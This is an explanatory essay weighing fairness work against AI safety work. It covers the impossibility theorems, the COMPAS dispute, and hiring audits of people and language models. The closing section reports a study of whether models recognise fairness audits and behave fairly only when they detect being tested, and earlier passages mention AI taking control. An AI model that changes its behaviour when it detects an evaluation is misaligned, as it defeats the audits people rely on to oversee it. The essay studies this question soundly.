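# Does reducing bias in AI matter less than reducing its threats?

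## The argument for putting threats before bias

People who study the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which to tackle first. Some give priority to discrimination by AI systems already in use, and others to large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks, new weapons and the loss of human control over AI. The disagreement affects how money is spent. Suppose a public body can afford only one project. It could audit the software employers use to screen job applicants, by sending each tool thousands of paired applications that differ only in the applicant's name and counting how often the tool favors one name over the other. Or it could pay security specialists to find out whether the newest AI models help attackers break into computer networks. The British government made a choice of this kind in 2025, when it told its AI Security Institute to concentrate on security and not on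 bias.

An official who would rather fund tests for threats than audits for bias might reason like this. Employers discriminated long before they had software, and audits won't end discrimination. The software may be no worse than the managers it replaces. An attack on a hospital network could hurt a great many people, and few specialists know how to test a model for that danger. The same money can't fund both, so it should go to the tests. Each step has serious defenders, but fairness researchers dispute both the steps and the conclusion.

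### What the terms mean

Bias is a systematic difference in how a person, institution or program treats or misjudges groups of people. Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, gives the example of a system that refuses women the credit card limits it would grant to equally qualified men. A lender whose mistakes fall evenly on everybody is not biased in this sense. Statisticians use the word more widely, for any systematic departure from the truth. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, their guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warn that this statistical sense misses much of the risk. They also describe the two forms of discrimination that American courts recognise. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse than similar people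 because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a rule that looks neutral but falls harder on a protected group.

Inductive bias is a neutral technical term for the assumptions any learning system needs to generalise from examples to new cases. A spam filter, for example, could not classify new messages without assuming that those resembling old spam are probably spam too. "All AI is biased" is therefore trivially true in this sense, but we cannot infer from it how a hiring tool treats women.

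Fairness work, such as auditing hiring software, is research, auditing and regulation aimed at discrimination by AI systems. It makes up a large part of AI ethics, which also covers privacy, misinformation, intellectual property and AI's energy use.

A threat is a way AI could cause large-scale harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, as when a criminal gang uses a model to shut down hospitals. Existential risk is much narrower and covers only human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual example is an AI system more capable than people that takes control and keeps it. Most threats are much less severe. A country can recover from a week without working hospitals, for example. Safety work is research, testing and regulation aimed at threats from AI, such as the cyberattack tests, and the field is called AI safety.

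Many of the best-known statements in this debate compare bias with extinction, but not every threat from AI is existential. A reader who finds extinction far-fetched could still prefer safety work to fairness work because of cyberattacks alone.

### Two research communities and their names

AI ethics and AI safety developed separately. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces AI ethics to studies of algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. AI safety has older roots in control theory, where mid-twentieth-century writers asked how to keep a machine to its makers' purposes. The field now consists largely of people who set out to reduce existential risk. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) credits Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) with many of their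 basic ideas.

Bristow and colleagues think the fields' main disagreement is factual, over how likely it is that anyone will build AI agents that people cannot control. Safety researchers generally expect this to become possible if development continues. Ethics researchers put the probability near zero for the foreseeable future. The fields also tend to hold different values. Safety researchers tend to be utilitarian, counting the interests of as many people as possible, including future generations. Ethics researchers tend to give extra weight to people who are already the most disadvantaged. So two people could agree on every probability and still divide the public body's budget differently.

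The two fields have had little contact, and it has often been hostile. Häggström recounts an admission by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who took leave from his university in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. Months earlier, Aaronson had thought that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but he then learned that the two communities "despise each other". The quarrel reached the general public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter drew over 30,000 signatures and an angry response from researchers who thought it favoured speculative risks over harms the industry was already causing. That complaint was still being made in November 2026, when Mills (2026) reported it from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business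 school, in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*.

Publication records show the same separation. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. The two fields overlap more in subject than in authorship. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examines 3,555 papers and identifies concerns common to both fields, including transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

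The names "ethics" and "safety" make the division look clearer than it is. If police arrest someone because face-recognition software matched the wrong face, that person has an immediate safety problem, and Bristow and colleagues object to any use of "safety" that leaves such cases out. The name "ethics" is also misleading, because a duty to protect future generations is itself an ethical claim. The meaning of "AI safety" has also changed. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, it once referred to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. MIT Technology Review's *Forget Killer Robots* opens with a remark that John Giannandrea, then Google's head of AI, made to a reporter, that biased data was "the real safety question".

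The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are no better, because discrimination will be around for a long time and, as Häggström points out, many experts now expect the decisive advances in AI within years. The participants also don't divide neatly into two camps. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies. "Fairness work" and "safety work" avoid some of these problems because they describe what a project is for, regardless of who carries it out.

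### The four premises

Set out in full, the official's reasoning has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Bias persists in human and machine decisions, and nobody can eliminate it.
2. Biased AI adds little harm to the biased human decisions it replaces.
3. Work on threats does more good per unit of effort than work on bias.
4. Effort is limited, so work on one displaces work on the other.

Therefore the next unit of effort should go to threats.

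This argument combines the views of different people. Many hold one or two of its four premises, but it is hard to find anyone who has defended all four together. Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, looked for safety researchers who want ethicists to step back and found little beyond the occasional snide remark.

Some people who support the first premise do not want to abandon fairness work. Schwartz and colleagues write that zero risk of bias in an AI system is not possible, but they still commit NIST to measuring and reducing it. Mathematicians have also proved impossibility theorems, under which several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once except in special cases. Clark (2024), in *What if discussions of bias in AI were mostly biased themselves?*, draws on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to argue that people are largely born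 with their biases and that education barely shifts them. His "biases" include errors of judgement unrelated to groups, so only part of that evidence concerns bias in the sense used here.

At a Toronto conference in June 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that year to speak freely about AI's dangers, proposed aiming for "a system that's significantly less biased than what it's replacing" rather than one with no bias at all (Hemmadi, 2023, *Existential risk of AI is 'not just science fiction'*). He called this relatively easy compared with the other problems he listed. The method, according to CTV News' *Godfather of AI shares 6 ways the tech might harm humans*, is to freeze the system's behaviour, analyse it and adjust its parameters.

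Hinton's target already includes the comparison that premise 2 depends on. If a manager wrongly passes over 30 qualified women a year and the software that replaces him passes over 32, the software's harm on this accounting is the extra two. If it passed over only 20, it would have done some good. Clark complains that most discussions of AI bias leave out this human baseline. He expects AI to prove less biased than teachers in education, his own field, but offers no side-by-side measurements. *If you worry about humanity, you should be more scared of humans* (2023), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, similarly argues that alarm about AI has drawn attention away from the outsized part people play in the same harms. The article still calls the dangers of AI real and important, so it does not go as far as saying that AI adds little.

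Premise 3 comes mainly from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. Their central idea is marginal value, which is the good done by the next unit of money or labour, not the size of the whole problem. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd gives the movement's usual test, which is to look for problems that are big, solvable and neglected, because an extra person achieves most there. Writers in the movement who apply the test to AI often grant that bias is important. They add that it is visible and current and that large technology companies and the press already attend to it, so a small group of donors and researchers will achieve more where fewer people are working. Hinton made the same point informally in the PBS interview *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies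 pose to society*, saying that many others talk about bias and that he wanted to talk about AI taking control.

The neglect argument also applies to law. The forum post *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* lists common replies to critics of safety work, including that laws already cover current harms while few regulations address extinction. The post also concedes premise 4, giving the example that lawyers paid to draft a bill against existential risk may leave out provisions on present harms. Many fairness researchers agree that attention is scarce, but they conclude that safety work distracts from present harms.

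Some safety advocates accept premise 3 but reject premise 4. An explainer for newcomers to AI safety, *Isn't the real concern with AI that it's biased?*, calls bias a real concern and says humanity can address both kinds of problem if it chooses to. It repeats a question from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton: should we ignore future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts? It still focuses on existential risk because it considers the danger from superintelligent AI imminent and of the greatest importance.

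The conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone. Premises 1 and 2 support the half of premise 3 that says fairness work returns little, but they can also count against it. If Hinton is right that bias is relatively easy to fix, then bias is a solvable problem, and solvability is one of the factors that raise a problem's priority under Todd's test.

### Three conclusions that people confuse

The four premises do not support the strongest conclusion, that bias does not matter. Reducing bias can be worthwhile even if nobody can eliminate it, just as towns pay for fire brigades though nobody can eliminate house fires. Even Clark, the most impatient of the writers quoted here, says that bias is an issue but that others exaggerate its size.

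To say that bias matters less is to rank the whole problem of bias below the whole problem of AI's threats in seriousness, as Hinton does. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Hinton calls the replacement of humans by digital intelligence "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", and adds that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention.

The four premises lead to a different conclusion, that extra effort does more good on threats than on bias. Extra effort doesn't always do the most good on the graver problem. Heart disease kills far more people than snakebite, yet in a district whose clinics have run out of antivenom, the next thousand pounds may save more lives if spent on antivenom than on cardiology. Similarly, even if threats are the graver problem, the next grant could do more good in fairness work if that work were cheap and short of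 staff. The answer also depends on who is spending and when. A labour inspectorate with trained auditors will get more from the hiring audit than a signals intelligence agency would. And if every funder moved to threats, fairness work would become the neglected field, and the next grant might do more good there.

### The opening reply from fairness researchers

Fairness researchers answer that present harm should come first because it is certain, falls on identifiable people and can be reduced today. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that existing systems already do concentrated damage, that work on it can begin without a scientific advance, and that there is little reason to trust a society unwilling to do this work with the risks of future AI. Joy Buolamwini, whose "Gender Shades" research exposed bias in products from leading technology companies,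 writes in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (2023) of people who lose access to health care, housing or work, and says that AI systems "can kill us slowly". Others dispute the comparison with human decision-makers. NIST's *AI Research* page warns that AI can increase the speed and scale of harmful biases, and Bohdal, Barez and colleagues (2023) describe how biased models can worsen real outcomes for a group, and how new models may then make those outcomes more common. On that view, counting this year's wrongful rejections misses some of the software's effects. The BMJ essay *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) objects to using human annihilation as the point of comparison, because almost any harm looks trivial beside it, including harms that are "hardly inconsequential" to the people who suffer them.

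## Whether bias can be eliminated in principle

Premise 1 is that bias persists in human and machine decisions and that nobody can eliminate it. Its defenders offer two theoretical arguments. The first is that no system can learn from examples without inductive bias. The second relies on the impossibility theorems, which apply when groups differ in how often their members reoffend, repay loans or fall ill. Only the second is relevant to discrimination, and the theorems prove less than people often assume.

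### Why every learning system needs inductive bias

Suppose a lender records whether each applicant has a job, owns a home and has repaid a loan before. These three yes-or-no facts give eight kinds of applicant. A program has to learn from past records who will repay, but the records cover only six of the eight kinds. If applicants of the same kind always behaved alike, four different rules would fit the records perfectly, because each of the two missing kinds could either repay or default. For each missing kind, two of the rules predict repayment and two predict default, so the records give no reason to prefer either prediction. The program needs another basis for choosing, such as a preference for simple rules or outside knowledge of lending, and that basis is its inductive bias.

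The computer scientist Tom Mitchell published this argument in 1980. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, accept it but point out that it shows little. Someone who knows the lending business may have excellent reasons for preferring one rule, so the choice is biased only in the sense that it goes beyond the records. The argument also doesn't imply that every bias is equally good, since at least one rule that fits the past data gets every new case wrong, or that the lender's program must prefer rules that turn down women.

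Statisticians have a related reason for tolerating bias, by which they mean consistent error in one direction. When data are scarce or noisy, a complicated model tends to fit accidents in the sample, so its predictions vary widely from one sample to another. A simpler model may be more biased and still be more accurate overall. Waters and Honenberger note that this benefit is only relative, because a model with less of both kinds of error would be better still. This argument too concerns error in general, and is not a reason to tolerate errors that fall mainly on one group.

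### Bias as asymmetry

To keep such meanings apart, Waters and Honenberger adopt the philosopher Thomas Kelly's definition of a bias as a "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". A bias in this sense need not be unfair to anyone. A biased coin, for example, breaks the symmetry between heads and tails. Waters and Honenberger sort the biases of AI systems into three types.

- Error bias is a mismatch between a model and the part of the world it represents, as when a survey sample contains too many city dwellers.
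- Inequality bias is a difference in how a system treats people, or data, from different groups. Most complaints about racial or gender bias are of this type.
- Process bias is a departure from an ideal way of reasoning, such as the rules of logic or probability.

A single case can belong to more than one type. If a shop's data misrepresent what women buy, a model trained on the data has an error bias, and its lower accuracy for women is an inequality bias.

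Waters and Honenberger consider error biases mostly bad, apart from those that make a model more accurate overall. Inequality biases can be good or bad. A hospital, for example, should give more attention to patients at higher risk, even though this treats people unequally. Unequal error rates between groups are usually bad, but some inequality of this sort is usually inevitable, for the mathematical reasons explained below. Among process biases, mental shortcuts are mostly harmful but sometimes help, and any system that learns must have some inductive bias. They insist that even when some bias of a given type is inevitable, no specific bias of that type is. A developer can still change the bias's direction and size.

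### The COMPAS dispute

The impossibility theorems grew out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a program that many American courts use when deciding on bail, sentences and parole. It scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, based on answers to a questionnaire that covers topics such as prior arrests, employment and housing, but not race.

In 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than black ones to have a low-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, since similar shares of the black and white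 defendants with that rating reoffended.

ProPublica and Northpointe both had their numbers right, but they disagreed about which fairness criterion to apply, meaning which measurable condition a decision system must meet across groups. ProPublica wanted equal error rates, and Northpointe wanted a rating to mean the same thing whoever received it. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) reports that researchers studying educational and employment tests had already shown in the 1960s and 1970s that several definitions of fairness cannot all be met at once.

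### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides. Her result needs four quantities, measured separately for each group:

- the base rate, p, is the share of the group that reoffends;
- the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags as high risk;
- the false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag;
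- the positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend.

Take a group of N people. Np of them reoffend, and the tool correctly flags Np × (1 − FNR) of these. The PPV then fixes the number of wrong flags. If 80% of flags are right, for example, there is one wrong flag for every four right ones. In general, the number of wrong flags is the number of right flags multiplied by (1 − PPV)/PPV. To get the false positive rate, divide the wrong flags by the number of people who do not reoffend, which is N(1 − p). N cancels, leaving

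FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If a tool has the same PPV and the same FNR in two groups, the last two factors are identical. The false positive rates can then be equal only if the base rates are equal or the tool never raises a false alarm. Consider two groups of 1,000 people and a tool with a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20% in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
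| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A high-risk rating is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool identifies the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be rated high-risk as those in group B.

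A court could insist on equal false positive rates, but it would have to give up something else. To lower group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping the PPV at 80%, the tool would have to miss 80% of group A's reoffenders instead of 20%. The court could instead let group B's false positive rate rise to 20% and keep the false negative rate unchanged. Only half of the people flagged in group B would then reoffend, compared with 80% in group A, so judges would have reason to read the same rating differently for each group.

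In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so ratings that were equally reliable for both groups were certain to produce some imbalance in errors. Chouldechova calculated that matching the two false positive rates while keeping the ratings equally reliable would have raised the false negative rate for black defendants to about 70%. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the reliability of the ratings differ between groups.

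*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result about three conditions for scores expressed as probabilities. Calibration within groups means that, in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 70% reoffend, and likewise for every other score. Balance for the positive class means that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class requires the same for people who do not reoffend. All three can hold only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

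Smola and Smola give a short proof, illustrated here with numbers. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. Let x be the average score of reoffenders and y the average score of everyone else, and suppose both are the same in the two groups, as balance requires. With base rates of 50% and 20%, 0.5 = 0.5x + 0.5y and 0.2 = 0.2x + 0.8y. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so the tool would have to predict perfectly, giving every reoffender a score of 100% and everyone else zero.

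Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the result applies to human decision-makers as well as algorithms. It therefore supports premise 1, because when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, some systematic difference between groups will remain by at least one reasonable measure.

However, this support applies only to predictions of this kind. Suppose a hiring tool gives a CV a lower score when only the name is changed. Theorems about base rates don't make that unavoidable. A developer can prevent it by withholding names from the tool, although other details in the CV may still reveal an applicant's sex or ethnicity.

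Smola and Smola also prove, more broadly, that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a system is fair. Each criterion compares the average of some quantity in two groups, such as the share of people the system selects. Two groups can match on every average in a finite list and still differ on another, even when their base rates are equal. A well-chosen longer list shrinks the largest difference that could remain, but never to zero.

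This is the strongest form of premise 1, partly because so many differences between groups count as unfairness under it. Almost any numerical feature of the data can serve as a criterion in the theorem. If a bank's female applicants are on average two years older than its male applicants, some criterion fails, but few people would call the bank biased for that reason.

### How far disparities can shrink

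The theorems concern exact equality on several criteria at once. They set no fixed minimum for the gap between groups, which shrinks as prediction improves. If a new tool raised the PPV in the example above from 80% to 95% and left the false negative rate at 20%, the false positive rates would fall from 20% and 5% to about 4% and 1%. The ratio between the groups would still be four to one, as the equation requires, but the number of people wrongly flagged would drop from 140 to about 30.

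*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) turns this observation into a general rule for predictions with a yes-or-no outcome. The rule applies to scores that are accurate on average for the whole population. The weighted sum of a score's departures from calibration and from the two balance conditions equals the "total unfairness budget", which is the model's mean-squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the positive outcomes and its share of the negative ones. In the example, group A accounts for 500 of the 700 reoffenders (71%) and 500 of the 1,300 others (38%), a difference of 33 percentage points. A developer cannot change that difference by improving the model, but halving the error halves the budget.

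When Elzayn and Goldin trained models on the COMPAS data, those with more information about defendants made smaller errors and had less total unfairness. Standard software for reducing bias tended to improve one fairness criterion at the expense of another, and where it also made predictions less accurate, total unfairness grew. But total unfairness is a net sum, in which unfairness towards one group can cancel unfairness towards the other, so a small total can hide large disparities.

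Many users of these systems would settle for near equality. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV that two groups could have while staying within a given tolerance of each other. The count rose from 3,640 with exact equality to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten percentage points. With a five-point tolerance, there were still many combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points, as they do in the COMPAS data, where the gap is 12 points.

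Their tests on five real datasets gave mixed results. For employment in New York, with people grouped by race, they could approximately meet all three criteria no matter how many people they selected. For a Ukrainian-language exam, with students grouped by sex, they found no solution, although the base rates, about 4% and 11%, differed by only 6.4 percentage points. Both rates were also far from 50%, which makes solutions scarcer.

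Bell and colleagues already knew every outcome when they searched for a set of people whose selection would satisfy the criteria. Their results prove that such a set exists, but a developer has to find it using only what is known beforehand. Kleinberg and colleagues had also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which the data must come close to equal base rates or perfect prediction as the tolerance shrinks towards zero. The two results are compatible because five percentage points is a generous tolerance. In a court system, a five-point gap in false positive rates means wrongly flagging 500 more people for every 10,000 who would not have reoffended. Judges might disagree about whether that is acceptable.

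All of this work takes base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, instead allow for people changing their behaviour in response to the system. A tax authority, for instance, can get more people to comply by raising the fine for those it classifies as evaders. In their design, the authority first adds some randomness to its classifications so that error rates match across groups. It then adjusts the fines or rewards for each group until the same share of each complies. Base rates are then equal, so the conflict between equal error rates and equal reliability disappears. However, two people with the same classification may face different fines because they belong to different groups. Penn and Patty compare this with fines that rise with income, though many people would object far more strongly to fines that varied by race.

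### Whether fairness requires every criterion

The theorems make unfairness inevitable only if fairness requires all the conflicting criteria. Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that it does not. He imagines that everyone receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A program reads each label and predicts heads when the chance is above one half. There are twenty people in each of two rooms. In room A, twelve people hold coins with a 75% chance of heads and eight hold coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten hold 60% coins and ten hold 40% coins.

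If the coins land in the proportions on their labels, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the program's false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, its false negative rate is 10% in A and 40% in B, and its predictions of heads are correct 75% of the time in A and 60% in B. These rates differ because the coins in room B are harder to predict. The program ignores the rooms and uses the best information anyone could have, so it seems perfectly fair. Yet it violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden examines, all except calibration within groups.

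*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that Hertweck wrote with three colleagues. Hedden's program judges each person by that person's own coin, which someone could toss a thousand times to learn its tendencies. A lender cannot watch one applicant take out a thousand loans, so its model has to judge the applicant by what similar people did. The coin example therefore does not settle what fairness requires of most machine learning systems, for which the other criteria may still be necessary.

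However, Hertweck and her colleagues do not show that these criteria are necessary for fairness, and Hedden's second example partly answers their objection. If borrowers are assigned to two rooms at random, a well-calibrated program that predicts loan defaults can fail the same criteria, although it treats nobody worse because of their room. Random rooms are still a poor stand-in for race or sex, which affect people's opportunities and therefore the facts that a model uses. Hedden acknowledges this difference, and he also allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, even if they are not unfair in themselves.

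Other philosophers dispute the place he gives to calibration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports Hu's objection that a score calibrated for men and women, or for black and white people, need not be calibrated for every other group those people belong to. It also describes Lazar and Stone's alternative standard, under which a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. A developer could meet that standard even when base rates differ, because it counts only avoidable inaccuracy as unfair.

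Hedden's argument weakens premise 1, since a calibrated program with unequal error rates might not be unfair. But anyone who uses his argument to defend fairness work must accept that it also weakens ProPublica's case against COMPAS, which relied on those unequal error rates.

### Where the base rates come from

The COMPAS data count people as reoffenders only if the authorities caught them. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch 80% of reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded base rates will be 40% and 25%. Anyone who puts those figures into the equation will conclude that unequal error rates are unavoidable, when the groups differ only in how often police catch reoffenders. The measured error rates will also be wrong, because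 some apparent false positives did reoffend.

Hiring data raise the same difficulty. If managers have been rejecting good female applicants for years, the company's records will show that fewer women than men succeeded, and a model will learn this as a fact about women. Adjusting the records does not reliably fix this. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The result looked fair by the traditional measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

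For these reasons, Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, treats fairness criteria as diagnostic tests. A gap in error rates may indicate discrimination somewhere in the system, and the remedy may lie outside the software, in how police patrol or a company recruits. The theorems do not establish how far those practices can change.

### From "cannot be eliminated" to "not worth reducing"

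Even if premise 1 is true in its strongest form, and some bias will remain whatever anyone does, reducing bias can still be a good use of effort, just as fire brigades are worth paying for although houses will keep catching fire.

Threats from AI will persist too. No developer can guarantee that nobody will ever misuse a model, and specialists who test one for dangerous abilities may miss some. If an official cancelled an audit of hiring software because bias will always exist, they would also have to cancel tests for cyberattack abilities to be consistent. Both safety work and fairness work should be judged by the harm they prevent.

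A defender of premise 1 could answer that bias persists because of diminishing returns, since the easiest improvements come first and the remaining bias is harder to remove. That may be so, but how much further effort would achieve is an empirical question. Narayanan offers some evidence from practice. He judges that the movement for algorithmic fairness has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions, though he credits public scrutiny and legal pressure with real changes, including Amazon's decision to scrap a CV-screening tool with a gender bias. He blames the movement's failures mostly on its narrow focus on discrimination. Companies could pass a bias audit without showing that their hiring tools worked, and people whom a program wrongly accused of welfare fraud often had no way to appeal. He proposes reforming the institutions that use these systems.

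## How biased current AI systems are, compared with people

We can prove mathematically that some disparity between groups will remain, but the official needs measurements to know how large it is and whether the manager whom the software replaces did any better. Premises 1 and 2 depend on such measurements. Hiring is a good place to look for them, because economists were testing employers for discrimination long before employers used AI to read CVs.

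### The human record

Economists measure discrimination in hiring with correspondence audits. They answer real job adverts with invented applications that match in education and experience but carry different names, and then count the replies. The employers don't know they are taking part. Because the economists assign the names at random, a consistent difference in replies must come from the names. Invented applicants never reach the interview, so an audit cannot detect discrimination at later stages. Names can also suggest social class, so a difference in replies may not be due to race alone.

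In the best-known audit, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with typically White names got 50% more callbacks than applicants with typically Black names. The gap was about 3.2 percentage points, since few applications of either kind got a callback. For a larger study in 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the gap in that study at 1.6 points, after allowing for differences between employers and occupations. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 2.1 points.

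The two audits covered different employers and places, so the fall from 3.2 points may not reflect progress. Keita and colleagues cite better evidence, a 2021 review by Lincoln Quillian and Arnfinn Midtbøen of over 140 studies from 30 countries. The review found that employers commonly discriminated by race and ethnicity, and that discrimination had barely declined over time. These findings strongly support premise 1 for human decisions. Lippens and colleagues (2023) pooled nearly all the correspondence experiments published between 2005 and 2020, and found that employers discriminated at least as severely against older, disabled and less attractive applicants as against ethnic minorities.

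### When only the name changes

Gao and colleagues applied the same method to fourteen large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They took about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in a pair had the same schooling, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers instructed each model to act as a hiring manager, gave it one application at a time, and had it answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

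The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. It gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. In the remaining 1,396 pairs, it chose the White name 953 times and the Black name 443 times. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names (by more than chance would easily explain). Nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, although two of those gaps are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no significant gap.

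Gao and colleagues ran a similar comparison between men and women on thirteen of the models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Models that leaned towards White names also tended to lean towards men, as a selection of the results illustrates:

| Model | Race gap (percentage points) | Gender gap (percentage points) |
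|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 for Black names | no clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | no clear gap | no clear gap |

Gao and colleagues suspect that the change came from post-training, the stage at which a developer adjusts how a model responds after training it on a large amount of text. Their explanation is plausible, but they compared finished models and did not test what happened during any developer's training.

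Their experiment was also narrow. Names were the only signal of race, every model received the same prompt, and the team switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some newer models can do before they answer. Most importantly, the contrast between generations depends on a single model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested several models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-3.5, and found that overall, women were 14% more likely than men to be hired on the same CV. So the older models did not all favour men, and GPT-3.5-turbo may not be typical of its generation.

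### Models that recognise the test

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the bias found in a model is determined by how the question is put to it. An earlier study of charitable aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 prompts to five models from 2026, and within each comparison the applications differed only in the applicant's name. The models rated an applicant from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four candidates.

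Vohra and Ravikiran made 36 comparisons across three domains, four demographic contrasts and three formats. At the usual threshold, one or two would look significant by chance. After correcting for this, they found no significant differences. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the shortlisting gap was 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Black applicants were rated about 0.05 points higher on the five-point scale, but that difference was too small to be significant after the correction.

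An experiment can also find no disparity because it is too crude to detect one. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings and confirmed that their method detected the larger ones. After an additional run, they could rule out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the one in the charity study, but not one that large in lending or triage.

Candidates whom the researchers listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking. In standardised units, this effect was roughly twice the largest effect of race or gender on the same rankings, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that it was larger.

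Vohra and Ravikiran also showed the models the earlier requests and asked what each had been for. When a request contained one application under four names, the models picked "fairness test" from a list every time, and gave a similar answer in their own words 89% of the time. They also ranked all four candidates equally in every such case. The models gave the same ties, and named a fairness or bias test just as often, when the four applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't clearly show that the models were behaving well because they were being observed. A tie between identical applications is therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat candidates who really differ.

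The researchers mixed stronger and weaker applications in some of the rankings so that no single request would look like an audit. The models' responses identified these as fairness tests, unprompted, only 2% of the time, and no demographic gap remained statistically significant after correction. This is some evidence against the suspicion that models treat different names fairly only when they detect a test.

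The study was limited to twelve invented applications in each domain and forty names, with short prompts and, where possible, no step-by-step reasoning. Vohra and Ravikiran say that they may have missed small effects and that their results do not show that any working system is fair. The average across five models can also hide a gap in one of them. Qwen3.5-397B, which both teams tested, favoured Black names by 1.04 points in the larger experiment by Gao and colleagues.

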